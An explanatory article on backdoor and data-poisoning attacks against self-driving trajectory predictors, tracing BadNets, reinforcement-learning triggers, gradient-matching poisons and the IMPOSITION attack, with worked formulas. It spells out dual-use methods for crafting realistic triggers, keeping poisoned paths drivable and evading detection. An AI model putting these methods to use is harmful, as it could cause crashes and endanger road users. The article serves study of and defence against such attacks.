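# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on trajectory prediction models

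## How trajectory predictors work and what a backdoor is

Trajectory prediction means forecasting where road users will move over the next few seconds from their recent positions. In a self-driving car, a learned model forecasts the movements of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and the car plans its own movement around those forecasts. A backdoor attack is a form of data poisoning in which an attacker alters some of the driving records used to train the model. The altered records train the model to give a chosen wrong forecast whenever a nearby vehicle moves in a particular way, and to forecast normally otherwise. Researchers demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers in 2017, and the first such attacks on trajectory predictors date from 2023.

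### From observed positions to forecast paths

The predictor sits between perception and planning. Perception turns camera images and laser range measurements into a list of objects and tracks each one over time. The predictor receives a neighbouring car as a short series of coordinates on a plan seen from above. The planner then picks a path and speed that keep clear of the places where the other objects will probably be. If the predictor forecasts that the car in the next lane is about to cut in, the planner may brake, even if that car stays in its lane.

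Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023) define the task formally in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*. At time t, the model receives a map of the lanes and a vehicle's last O (x, y) positions, from step t−O+1 to step t. It must output the next T positions, from step t+1 to step t+T. Most of the attack papers use 2 seconds of observed positions and forecast the next 3 or 6 seconds, depending on the dataset. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction*, a public benchmark task, instead supplies 1 second of history and requires a joint forecast for two interacting road users over 8 seconds.

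The map matters because vehicles mostly follow lanes. *Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical map. It stores the centre line of each lane as a chain of short straight lines, and records each lane segment's turn direction, whether it lies in an intersection, and which lane segments lead into and out of it. Early predictors drew the map and the vehicles' tracks as a picture and passed it to an image network. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) notes that drawing the scene can waste computation and lose information where objects overlap, and that later models represent the map and tracks as lists of coordinates instead.

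A forecast for one car must also account for the others. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) describes a move towards attention layers and graph neural networks for this purpose. Before the attention layer runs, the network condenses each vehicle's 2 seconds of motion, and each piece of lane, into a vector (a list of numbers). Roughly, the attention layer then compares the vector of the vehicle being forecast with every other vector in the scene and turns each comparison into a weight. It adds the weighted mixture of the other vectors to the vehicle's own, and later layers compute the forecast from the result. A graph network does something similar but passes information only along links between particular pairs, such as two neighbouring cars or a car and its lane.

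When a car ahead brakes, its vector changes, which changes the vector of the car behind and shortens that car's predicted path. Vehicles that a driver would ignore can also affect the forecast through the same arithmetic. Training determines which comparisons between vectors produce large weights, so a pattern in the training data can affect those weights whether it reflects real traffic or an attacker inserted it.

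Most current models output several candidate paths. A car waiting at a stop line may go straight or turn right, and a single path averaging the two would run over the kerb. Chang and colleagues argue that a self-driving car needs predictions of many plausible outcomes, not just the most likely one. Some models start from a set of typical paths and adjust them, while others pick likely end points on the drivable area and then fill in a path to each.

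### Measuring the error

Suppose a forecast has three steps and the vehicle actually drives straight ahead. The model predicts two candidate paths: A begins a left turn, and B goes straight but lags 3 metres behind. All coordinates are invented and in metres.

| Step | True position | Candidate A | Distance from truth | Candidate B | Distance from truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 0 | (2, 0) | 3 |
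| 2 | (10, 0) | (10, 1) | 1 | (7, 0) | 3 |
| 3 | (15, 0) | (12, 4) | 5 | (12, 0) | 3 |

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over all steps, which for candidate A is (0 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 2 m. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step, which for candidate A is √(3² + 4²) = 5 m. Candidate B has an ADE and FDE of 3 m.

With several candidates, researchers usually report the best one. The measure minADE_k is the lowest ADE among k candidates, and minFDE_k is the lowest FDE. Here minADE_2 is 2 m, from candidate A, while minFDE_2 is 3 m, from candidate B. The reason for taking the minimum is fairness: a model should not lose marks for a sensible right turn just because the driver went straight. (The price is that errors in every other candidate go unrecorded, which turns out to be useful to an attacker.)

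Papers define minADE differently. Chang and colleagues define it as the ADE of the candidate with the lowest FDE, because they want to score a single best forecast. Under that definition, the minADE in the example is 3 m instead of 2 m. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

Trajectory predictors make large errors even without an attack. On Argoverse, a rule that assumes each vehicle keeps its average observed velocity has an FDE of 7.89 m after 3 seconds. Chang and colleagues also tested a method that looks up the most similar past trajectories. Its minADE fell from 3.45 m with one guess to 1.71 m with six, so the number of candidates alone can halve the reported error. On the other main dataset, nuScenes, Messaoud and colleagues trained Autobot, an attention-based predictor, on clean data and report an ADE of 3.5 m and an FDE of 7.8 m when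 it is scored on a single path. A forecast from a clean model can therefore end two lane-widths from where the vehicle actually goes, though these measures do not separate a misjudged speed from a wrong lane.

### The two datasets

nuScenes began as a general driving dataset. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, released 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore, with a labelled box around every object. The labels come twice a second, so 2 seconds of history amount to about four positions and the standard 6-second forecast to twelve. One scene yields many prediction instances, and the official split has 32,186 of them for training, 8,560 for validation and 9,041 for testing.

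Chang and colleagues built the Argoverse forecasting set specifically for prediction. Most cars at any moment are parked or moving at a nearly constant speed, which makes them poor test material. They therefore searched 1,006 hours of driving in Pittsburgh and Miami for vehicles that were at intersections, turning, changing lanes or in dense traffic. The result was 324,557 sequences of 5 seconds, sampled ten times a second: the model sees 20 positions and predicts 30. The training part has 205,942 sequences. (The published sizes of the three parts add up to 1,000 fewer than the stated total.)

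How a dataset was made affects how easily someone could tamper with it. Argoverse's paths come from automatic tracking, and Chang and colleagues say the dataset is too large to verify exhaustively, so it contains some noise and error. Scale AI, an outside contractor, labelled nuScenes using several rounds of quality control that Fong and colleagues call undocumented. The nuScenes team then checked the position and orientation of every box. A developer who downloads Argoverse is therefore relying on paths that nobody has checked one by one, though none of this is evidence that anyone has altered either dataset.

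### What makes a backdoor a backdoor

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used a network that finds and classifies US traffic signs and a dataset of 8,612 images. Gu and colleagues pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto copies of stop-sign images, labelled those copies as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on the altered and clean images together. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

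Some of the damage is not visible in the average. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square, and to 76.3% with a picture of a bomb. A user who checked each class separately might have noticed. The Register's *Boffins bust AI with corrupted training data* said that a compromised vehicle would not stop at all, but the experiment tested only the sign detector, not a vehicle.

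Gu and colleagues define a backdoored model by two conditions, which also apply to trajectory prediction. First, the model must reach the accuracy its user requires on held-out validation data, or the user will reject it. Second, for every input x that has a certain property, called the trigger, the model must give an output l(x) that the attacker chose and that differs from an honestly trained model's output.

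The first condition separates a backdoor from untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts data simply to make the model worse. That damage shows up on ordinary inputs, so a routine validation test tends to expose it. Gu and colleagues make the same objection even to an earlier attack that aimed at one particular class: poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify that class 99% of the time, with or without any trigger, and a validation set would have revealed it. (They also use the word "untargeted" in another sense, for a backdoor that makes triggered inputs come out wrong in any way at all.)

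A backdoor also differs from an attack on a finished model, in which the attacker leaves training alone and searches for a small change to the input that makes the model fail. Gu and colleagues liken such inputs to bugs in a model that nobody has tampered with. For a trajectory predictor, the search might find a slightly odd approach path that causes a wrong prediction in one scene. A backdoor attacker instead picks a convenient manoeuvre first, then uses training to make the model fail when that manoeuvre appears. Messaoud and colleagues point out that most security research on trajectory prediction up to 2023 concerned attacks on finished models.

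### Poisoning rates, labels and surrogates

The poisoning rate is the share of training scenes that the attacker has altered. A rate of 5%, the lowest in most of the experiments with predictors, is about 1,600 instances in nuScenes or 10,300 sequences in Argoverse. When Gu and colleagues raised the proportion of poisoned images in a handwritten-digit dataset, the trigger worked more reliably but the network made more mistakes on clean digits.

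The label in a trajectory dataset is the recorded path that the vehicle drove next, whereas a person assigns the labels in a set of road-sign images. An attacker who alters a trajectory label replaces the recorded coordinates with the implanted response, which is the wrong path the model is meant to learn. A car that drove straight on then appears to brake or turn right. Because cars do brake and turn, a reviewer is less likely to notice this change than a stop sign labeled "speed limit", which looks wrong to anyone who opens the file.

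Some altered futures are visibly wrong, for instance because the path leaves the road. A poisoned example has a clean label when its recorded future looks correct for the scene shown, even though the attacker may have changed the path, the map or both. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues test for this by checking that the path stays on the road and that its heading matches the direction of the lane.

A surrogate model is a predictor that the attacker trains privately. Attackers use one to compute the most effective alteration, because they usually cannot access the victim's model. They optimise the alteration against the surrogate and rely on the poison having a similar effect on the victim's model. An attacker who designs a trigger by hand, such as a hard brake, does not need a surrogate.

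### The usual threat model

In *BadNets*, the user outsources all of the training to the attacker, who can change the learning settings or even write the network's weights by hand. Work on trajectory predictors mostly assumes a weaker attacker. In Messaoud and colleagues' version, the attacker can alter a fraction of the training scenes, including the recorded futures, but does not control the training procedure, the loss function (the formula that scores errors during training) or the final model. The developer unknowingly trains on the altered data, tests the model on clean scenes, finds nothing wrong and installs it in cars. The attacker later drives near one of those cars and performs the trigger.

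The attacker cannot enter coordinates directly into another car's system, so the trigger has to be motion that the car's own sensors measure. A vehicle must be physically able to perform that motion, and Messaoud and colleagues add that it should not endanger the attacker. The implanted response is less constrained because no vehicle has to drive it. It only needs to be roughly drivable, so that the defender does not spot it easily.

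Papers make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues call their attack black-box, meaning that the attacker knows nothing about the victim's model, but in their main experiments the attacker has the entire training set. That is a reasonable assumption for a public dataset but a strong one for a company's private driving logs. Assuming that the attacker can also alter those logs is stronger still.

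### When the output is a path

For a backdoor in a classifier, the attack success rate is the proportion of inputs with the trigger that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended, such as stop signs with a sticker that it labels "speed limit". Messaoud and colleagues remark that the concept of a backdoor has to be rethought for trajectory predictors because they output coordinates rather than classes. Every forecast is wrong by some distance, so someone has to decide how large an error counts as a successful attack.

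Researchers have measured how far the triggered forecast is from two reference paths. If it lies close to the implanted response, the model has learned what the attacker taught. If the trigger pushes it away from the path the vehicle would really have taken, the attack has done harm. These two measures can disagree. Suppose the vehicle really ends at (15, 0), the attacker wants a forecast that ends at (12, −4), and the triggered model predicts (14, −2). The forecast is 2.2 m from the true endpoint, which may well be enough to disturb a planner, but it is still closer to that endpoint than to the attacker's, which is 2.8 m away.

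The cut-off for counting a forecast as wrong is also a choice. Prediction benchmarks already had one in the miss rate, the share of cases in which the best candidate ends too far from the true position. Chang and colleagues define it with a threshold of 1.0 m in one sentence and 2.0 m in the next, and use 2 m for their results. A fixed threshold would be of little use for judging an attack on Autobot, whose single-path forecasts on nuScenes end 7.8 m off on average even without an attack. A sensible test has to compare the backdoored model with a clean one on the same scenes. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues do this with tCA and tASR, which adapt clean accuracy and attack success rate to trajectories using thresholds in metres.

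Even a good comparison of distance errors leaves out their direction. If one forecast puts a neighbouring car 2 m too far back in its own lane, and another puts it 2 m to the side, in the path of the self-driving car, both have the same FDE. But only the second is likely to make the self-driving car brake.

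## Before 2023: motion as a trigger and the methods later attacks reused

The trigger in *BadNets*, the yellow square, appears in a single image. It was not obvious that a network could also learn a manoeuvre as a trigger, because a manoeuvre lasts several seconds and none of its individual positions has to look unusual. The first evidence came from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act rather than to forecast.

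### Backdoors in networks that act

In reinforcement learning, a network observes its surroundings at each time step, chooses an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts the network to maximize its total reward over time. There are no recorded answers to relabel, so the attacker usually changes the reward. For example, a simulated car might normally lose points for crashing, but the attacker could reward it for crashing once the trigger has appeared.

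The earliest attacks still used images. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in networks that play Atari video games by altering as little as 0.025% of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a research programme on backdoors, describes the method as very similar to the image backdoors that the programme's team was building at the time.

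*Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) used a particular combination of the surrounding cars' positions and speeds as the trigger for a backdoor in a self-driving car's controller. In the simulations, human-driven cars circle a track with one or two lanes, where small differences in speed grow into stop-and-go waves, and one self-driving car smooths the waves out. Wang and colleagues retrained that car's controller on a mixture of genuine data and data containing the trigger. When the trigger appeared, the car either braked and accelerated in a way that brought the congestion back, or drove into the car in front. Without the trigger, its total reward fell by at most 1%. A malicious driver nearby could produce the trigger "to an extent", since it depended partly on the positions of the other cars.

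That trigger still captures only a single moment. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) instead used a sequence of actions. They used the term "in-distribution trigger" for one that belongs to the data the model normally sees, such as a lane change in traffic, as opposed to a yellow square on a stop sign.

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) then showed that an opponent in a two-player game can trigger a backdoor with its own legal moves, without tampering with the network's observations. The team trained one policy to win and another to lose quickly, generated games in which the losing policy took over after the trigger, and trained a single network to imitate the resulting behaviour. Across four games, the victim's winning rate dropped by 17% to 37% when the opponent performed the trigger. The defence *Plan2Cleanse*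 (2026) still builds its test cases on this model.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, defined such sequences precisely. *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a trigger as a set of conditions on consecutive observations, such as d₁ − d₂ < 20 and d₃ − d₂ > 10. The values 50, 40 and 55 meet both conditions, but no single value is a trigger on its own. They tested the attack on a scheduler that assigns computing jobs to machines. After the trigger, they replaced each reward r with 1 − r for a set number of steps, and they report an attack success rate of 97.5%.

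### A car that crashes after another car's manoeuvre

Later that year, Yu and Liu (2022), in *Don't Watch Me*, applied the idea to driving. Their trigger combines conditions on where the attacker's car is relative to the self-driving car with a list of commands that the attacker's car carries out. In one highway example, the attacker's car starts 30 to 60 metres ahead in the lane to the right. It moves left into the self-driving car's lane while accelerating to 25 m/s, cruises for one time step, then moves back to the right and slows to 20 m/s.

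In 30% of training runs, the simulator checked for a car in a suitable starting position and, if it found one, made that car perform the trigger. For a limited period afterwards, the network received a reward for crashing and for closing in on the car ahead. This replaced the normal reward, which penalises crashes and favours speed and a safe gap.

Yu and Liu compared three controllers. One had a recurrent layer, which carries forward information from earlier time steps, another had an attention layer over the neighbouring cars, and the third had both. The table gives the share of triggers after which the self-driving car crashed within the planned period.

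| Scenario | Memory only | Attention only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, first trigger | 39% | 4% | 100% |
| Highway, second trigger | 33% | 5% | 100% |
| Two-way road | 64% | 0% | 100% |
| Roundabout | 79% | 31% | 98.5% |

The combined controller was also the best driver of the three overall without an attack. This makes sense because the trigger is a relation between two cars over several steps, and a network must be able to represent such relations both to respond to them in traffic and to learn them as a trigger. Trajectory predictors also encode motion over time and compare vehicles, so these results gave some reason to expect them to be vulnerable too.

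The backdoor reduced the combined controller's reward in normal driving by at most 3.1%. The clean version crashed in 20% of roundabout runs, so a few of the backdoored car's crashes there might have happened anyway. Chance is unlikely to explain most of them, because the backdoored car crashed 1.8 seconds after the trigger on average. On the two-way road, the attacker drove two places ahead of the self-driving car, sped up and then slowed down, and the self-driving car ran into the vehicle between them.

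A real car may not be able to perform all of these triggers. In the second highway trigger, the attacker's car goes from below 22 m/s to above 29.5 m/s in a single time step. Yu and Liu write that surrounding cars act every 0.2 seconds, but elsewhere describe a one-step cruise as lasting 1 second. Even in 1 second, almost no road car could gain 7.5 m/s at that speed.

Yu and Liu also assume outsourced training, as in *BadNets*, so their attacker controls the rewards and the training procedure as well as the data. *BAFFLE* (2022) notes that such attacks often assume this access. The high success rates therefore don't show what an attacker could achieve just by adding altered recordings to a dataset, even though they do show what a network can learn.

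Two detection methods developed for classifiers, spectral signatures and activation clustering, failed to pick out the 494 poisoned samples in a set of 24,000. *A Spatiotemporal Backdoor Attack Against Behavior-Oriented Decision Makers in Metaverse* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a journal article from the same group, describes what appears to be a later version of the attack. This version succeeds more than 98% of the time and changes clean performance by less than 1%. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same form of trigger against teams of networks, and *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) extends triggers to several vehicles.

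Pourkeshavarz and colleagues overlook *Stop-and-Go* when they write that researchers had studied backdoors only in classification tasks. The controller in *Stop-and-Go* outputs accelerations rather than class labels. However, nobody had yet attacked a model that forecasts paths with a backdoor.

### Backdoors in time-series classifiers

Time-series classifiers are closer to trajectory predictors in that they learn from a fixed set of recordings that an attacker can edit. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on three types of network across 13 datasets, including heart signals and earthquake readings, with 10% of the training series poisoned.

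Triggers copied from image attacks worked poorly on time series. At 10% poisoning, overwriting 5% of a series with its highest and lowest values made the classifier output the attacker's class in only 42.5% to 62.4% of cases, depending on the dataset and network. Jiang and colleagues cite 99% for a checkerboard pattern on handwritten digits at the same poisoning rate. They attribute the difference to a time series containing fewer numbers than an image, which leaves less room for a pattern that is both effective and inconspicuous. Vehicle tracks are even shorter, with only eight numbers in the usual nuScenes history.

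They solved this with a second network, a generator, that produces a small trigger tailored to each series. They trained the generator and the classifier in alternation, so the generator found patterns the classifier would respond to while the classifier learned to associate those patterns with the attacker's class. The generator could change each value by at most 10% of the signal's range.

The attack worked better when the attacker trained the final model. Its success rate was then 100% in 19 of 39 experiments and averaged 98.2% in the other 20. When the attacker could only poison the data, as in most work on trajectory predictors, the success rate averaged 81.6% and accuracy on clean series fell by about 5 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues say that this poisoning-only attack beat a simple noise trigger in every experiment, but their results show it doing slightly worse in two (75.8%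 against 75.9%, and 75.4% against 76.0%). In *TrojanTime*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025) later considered attackers who cannot access the training data and build a substitute dataset instead.

A generated trigger of this kind would be hard to use on the road. The attacker has to compute a new one for each input and add it to the signal, which a driver in another car cannot do. However, a driving trigger does not have to be small, because a lane change alters many coordinates by metres and still looks ordinary.

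### Keeping an altered path drivable

The later attacks needed ways to alter driving data without producing nonsense. A recorded path is only a list of coordinates, and an attacker who shifts them freely may create a car that slides sideways. The kinematic bicycle model prevents this. It simplifies a car to one steerable front wheel and one fixed rear wheel, neither of which slips. The car's state is its position (x, y), heading ψ and speed v, and the driver controls the acceleration a and the steering angle δ. If L is the distance between the wheels and Δt the length of a time step, the next state is:

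- x_next = x + v · cos(ψ) · Δt
- y_next = y + v · sin(ψ) · Δt
- ψ_next = ψ + (v / L) · tan(δ) · Δt
- v_next = v + a · Δt

Suppose a car with L = 2.7 m is travelling along the x-axis at 10 m/s, with time steps of half a second. If the driver steers 5 degrees to the left, the car moves 5 m straight ahead in the first step while its heading turns by about 9 degrees. In the second step it moves about 0.8 m sideways. To move one lane (3.5 m) sideways in that second step, it would need a steering angle of about 23 degrees, and its sideways acceleration would be roughly 1.6 times gravity, which ordinary tyres cannot hold.

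The equations alone would permit both that turn and the sudden burst of speed in *Don't Watch Me*, so an attacker also has to limit the acceleration a and the steering angle δ. The attacker can then search over values of a and δ within those limits instead of over coordinates, and a car could follow every path that the equations produce.

Cao and colleagues' *AdvDO* (2022) and Zhang and colleagues' *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) attacked predictors that were already trained. Both searched for small, physically plausible changes to a nearby vehicle's past motion that would make the forecast less accurate. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues later used this kind of search, constrained by the bicycle model, to design their trigger.

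### Bending the road

An attacker can also leave the vehicle's behaviour alone and change the map. Bahari and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Works, but Not Everywhere*, bent the lanes in recorded scenes to find road shapes on which predictors would send vehicles off the road. The general form of the transformation moves each lane point (l_x, l_y) to

(l_x, l_y + f(l_x − r)),

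where r marks where the bend begins and f is a smooth function that sets its shape. Suppose a lane runs straight along the x-axis, the bend begins at r = 20 m, and f(u) = u²/100 beyond that point and zero before it. The lane point at (40, 0) then moves to (40, 4), because f(20) = 4. The same transformation applies to vehicles' paths on the lane, so that they follow the new road.

The bend also limits how fast those vehicles can go. The example curve starts with a radius of 50 m, so with a typical grip coefficient of 0.7, a car can take it at no more than √(0.7 × 9.8 × 50), or about 18.5 m/s. A car recorded at 25 m/s would look wrong on the new road, so a careful attacker shortens its path.

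Bahari and colleagues bent the road to test a trained model. Changing the road is also useful for poisoning because a future path that looks wrong on the original road can look right on an altered one. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues exploited this with a lane function they chose.

### Matching gradients

The attacker must still decide which alteration will do the most damage after training. Let Δ be the attacker's changes to the data and θ(Δ) the weights of a network trained on the changed data. The attacker wants the Δ that makes θ(Δ) produce the chosen error, but the problem has two levels because θ(Δ) is itself the result of an entire training run. Testing one candidate for Δ means training a network from scratch. Working out how to improve it means tracing the effect of each change through every step of that training, which is infeasible for a deep network.

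*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced a substitute that needs less computation. A network learns by gradient descent. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, describing how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly, and each training step moves the weights in the opposite direction. The attacker defines a second loss, which is low when the model makes the desired error. If the training gradient of the poisoned examples points the same way as the gradient of the attacker's loss, an ordinary training step that reduces the training loss also reduces the attacker's loss.

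The attacker therefore minimises

A = 1 − (g_train · g_adv) / (‖g_train‖ ‖g_adv‖),

where g_train is the gradient from the poisoned examples and g_adv is the gradient of the attacker's loss. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. A is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed.

For a network with only two weights, take g_train = (3, 4) and g_adv = (4, 3). Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and both have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and A = 0.04. If the victim takes a training step of 0.01 times g_train, the attacker's loss falls by about 0.01 × 24 = 0.24. The poison therefore achieves 96% of the 0.25 reduction the attacker could have achieved by controlling the step directly and moving the same distance along g_adv.

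Computing A requires only the poisoned examples and one trained surrogate whose weights stay fixed. Gradient matching took less than four hours to poison ImageNet, a set of over a million images. Geiping and colleagues estimate that an earlier method, which imitates a few steps of training each time it adjusts the poison, would need more than 500 days on a graphics processor.

The shortcut assumes that the two gradients stay aligned throughout training. Geiping and colleagues prove that if they do, and the steps are small enough, training will drive the model towards the attacker's goal. But the attacker aligns the gradients for only one set of weights, and the victim's weights keep changing. In an experiment with ResNet-18, an image network, the alignment stayed positive during training, but this doesn't guarantee that it will in other cases.

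A black-box attack can also work much better when the attacker guesses the design of the victim's model and uses a surrogate of the same type. On a standard benchmark, poison made with a single ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded in 45% of trials against the same type of network but in only 8% against another type, VGG11. Using six surrogates of three types raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%.

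*Witches' Brew* makes the model misclassify particular images chosen in advance, without a trigger, so it is not quite a backdoor. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) added a trigger in *Sleeper Agent*. They defined the attacker's loss over many images with a small coloured patch added, so that the patch would work on images the attacker had never seen. The poisoned training images keep their correct labels and contain no patch, only faint changes to their pixels.

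Souri and colleagues also addressed the problem of changing weights by retraining the surrogate four times on the partly finished poison, which takes far less compute than retraining it at each of the 250 or so adjustments. They altered the images with the largest gradients, since those influence training most. With 1% of a 50,000-image dataset poisoned, the patch worked 85% of the time on ResNet-18, and clean accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 92.2%. With 0.1% poisoned, the patch worked 25% of the time.

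The formula for A requires only a loss with a gradient, so the model does not have to output a class. In trajectory prediction, the loss can be the distance in metres between the forecast and the attacker's chosen path. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues could therefore keep the *Sleeper Agent* procedure almost unchanged, including the periodic retraining, and adjust the shape of the lanes where Souri and colleagues had adjusted pixels.

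## June 2023: a combination of ordinary manoeuvres as the trigger

In June 2023, Pourkeshavarz and two colleagues posted *IMPOSITION*, short for "implicit backdoor attack through scenario injection", and claimed it as the first backdoor attack on a trajectory predictor. Its trigger is a traffic scenario in which several vehicles each do something normal at the same time. When that combination appears, the backdoored model is meant to forecast a lane change or a change of speed that does not happen. The same three researchers later replaced this attack with the lane-bending attack they presented in 2024 at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

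### Realistic, safe and rare

A trigger in *IMPOSITION* must be realistic, so that vehicles can physically perform it and it passes for normal traffic. It must also be safe enough for the attacker to perform without crashing, and rare enough that other drivers seldom produce it by accident.

If other drivers often produced the trigger, the self-driving car would misbehave when no attacker was around, and its developer would look for the cause. A common trigger is also harder to teach the model, because the clean training scenes would contain many examples of it followed by a normal future, which contradict the poisoned examples. Messaoud and colleagues later had this problem with triggers that consisted only of a car in a certain position.

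These requirements are hard to meet together. Holding a lane at a steady speed is realistic and safe but appears in nearly every scene, while swerving across two lanes is rare largely because it is dangerous. Combining several ordinary manoeuvres can meet all the requirements, since the combination can be rare even if each manoeuvre is common.

Suppose three nearby vehicles each perform a given manoeuvre in 5% of scenes. If they act independently, all three do so together in 0.05³ of scenes, or 0.0125%. That is about four of the 32,186 training instances in nuScenes. But drivers react to the same lights, queues and obstacles, so their manoeuvres are often linked. If each of the other two vehicles has a 50% chance of joining in once the first has started, the combination occurs in 1.25% of scenes, or about 400 instances. An attacker who poisons 5% of the data contributes only about 1,600 instances,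 so 400 that contradict them could matter.

### Building the scenario

The team designed some scenarios by hand and found others by optimisation. In one handcrafted scenario, the surrounding vehicles imitate the self-driving car. Another uses sudden breaks in otherwise steady motion.

Imitating the self-driving car usually produces a manoeuvre that suits the road, because that car is already driving there sensibly. But imitation is also the design most exposed to the problem of correlated traffic, since cars in a queue routinely copy each other. Real drivers also can't copy a movement until they have seen it. A nuScenes history contains only about four positions, so an attacker who reacts half a second late is a whole position behind.

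*IMPOSITION* takes its limits for the optimised scenarios from an attack on trained models. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) start with a random change Δ to a vehicle's past path H, shrink it until the changed path meets these limits, run the predictor and measure the error. They then adjust Δ in the direction that increases the error, and repeat the process up to 100 times.

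An acceptable path must stay within two limits. No position may move by more than 1 m. A car about 1.7 m wide in the middle of a lane about 3.7 m wide has (3.7 − 1.7) / 2 = 1 m to spare on each side. The vehicle's speed, its acceleration along and across the road, and the rate at which that acceleration changes must also stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's mean. Zhang and colleagues say this range covers 99.9% of the data if the values follow a normal distribution, but the correct figure is 99.7%.

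The shrinking step looks for the largest θ between 0 and 1 for which H + θΔ meets every limit. If the proposed change moves one point by 1.6 m, θ can be at most 0.625 to keep that move within 1 m, and every other change in the path shrinks by the same factor. The limits apply to each vehicle separately, which suits an attacker who wants each path to look ordinary and only the combination to be unusual.

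Paths found this way can still have a recognisable flaw. Those found by Zhang and colleagues changed acceleration frequently, which normal vehicles rarely do. The researchers used this pattern to detect altered paths and also tried smoothing them. Their countermeasures cut the error under attack by 28%. Smoothing might also weaken a trigger made of sudden breaks in motion, but a car that imitates its neighbour has no such breaks to smooth out.

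The attacker then has to fit the chosen scenario into many scenes. Copying recorded coordinates would not work. For example, pasting the path of a car travelling at 12 m/s onto a car that has been moving at 6 m/s would double its speed in one half-second step, an acceleration of about 1.2 times gravity. *IMPOSITION* therefore uses a vehicle model to adapt the behaviour to each scene. A vehicle model, such as the kinematic bicycle model, describes a single car in isolation, so the attacker can't use it to detect whether two adapted cars overlap or whether one has left the road.

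### A false lane change and a false speed change

The attacker can aim for a false lane change or a false speed change. In a false lane change, the model forecasts that a vehicle will move sideways when it is going straight on. Zhang and colleagues point out that braking for such a vehicle on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision. In a false speed change, the forecast position stays in the lane but is too far ahead or behind.

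ADE cannot tell these outcomes apart, so *IMPOSITION* reuses four directional measures from Zhang and colleagues, for errors to the left, to the right, forwards and backwards. Each has the form

D = (1/T) Σ (p − s) · r,

where p is the predicted position at a given step, s is the true position, r is an arrow of length 1 in the chosen direction and T is the number of steps. The dot product keeps only the part of the error that lies along r.

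Take a forecast with three steps whose errors are as follows:

| Step | Error to the left | Error backwards | Distance from truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1 m | 1.1 m |
| 2 | 1.5 m | 2 m | 2.5 m |
| 3 | 4 m | 3 m | 5 m |

The ADE is 2.9 m, and it would be the same if every sideways error were to the right. The directional measures give 2 m to the left and 2 m backwards. Zhang and colleagues treat an average deviation of half a lane width, about 1.85 m, as likely to affect the self-driving car's decisions, because the last predicted position is then probably in another lane. In this example, the last predicted position is 4 m too far to the left, more than a full lane width.

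Averaging can also hide errors, because a forecast that swings 2 m left and then 2 m right scores zero in both directions. The measure is undefined while a vehicle stands still, because it takes its direction from the vehicle's actual movement between steps.

### How much of the error comes from the poison

The abstract of *IMPOSITION* describes the attack as effective and reports that performance stays high in scenarios the attacker does not target. Judging either claim requires a comparison with a cleanly trained model, which *IMPOSITION* does not include.

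Published results for AgentFormer, an attention-based predictor, are a rough substitute. *AgentFormer* (2021) reports a minADE_5 of 1.86 m and a minFDE_5 of 3.89 m on nuScenes, and lists a minADE_5 of 1.88 m for Trajectron++, another widely used predictor. Because these figures come from different training runs, a difference of a few tenths of a metre between them and a poisoned model's results would prove little.

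The missing comparison matters even more for scenes with the trigger. Zhang and colleagues did not poison any training data, but 62.2% of their attacks shifted the forecast by more than half a lane width. An optimised scenario might therefore mislead a clean model too.

A predictor could plausibly learn a trigger spread over several vehicles. AgentFormer puts the positions of all vehicles at all observed times into one sequence and compares every entry with every other. It uses one set of weights for entries from the same vehicle and another for entries from different vehicles, so a forecast can depend directly on what a neighbouring car did a second earlier. Versions that handled time and interaction in separate networks did worse on nuScenes, with a minADE_5 of 1.99 to 2.17 m. The design that improves normal performance also lets the network represent the trigger, as with the controllers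 in *Don't Watch Me*.

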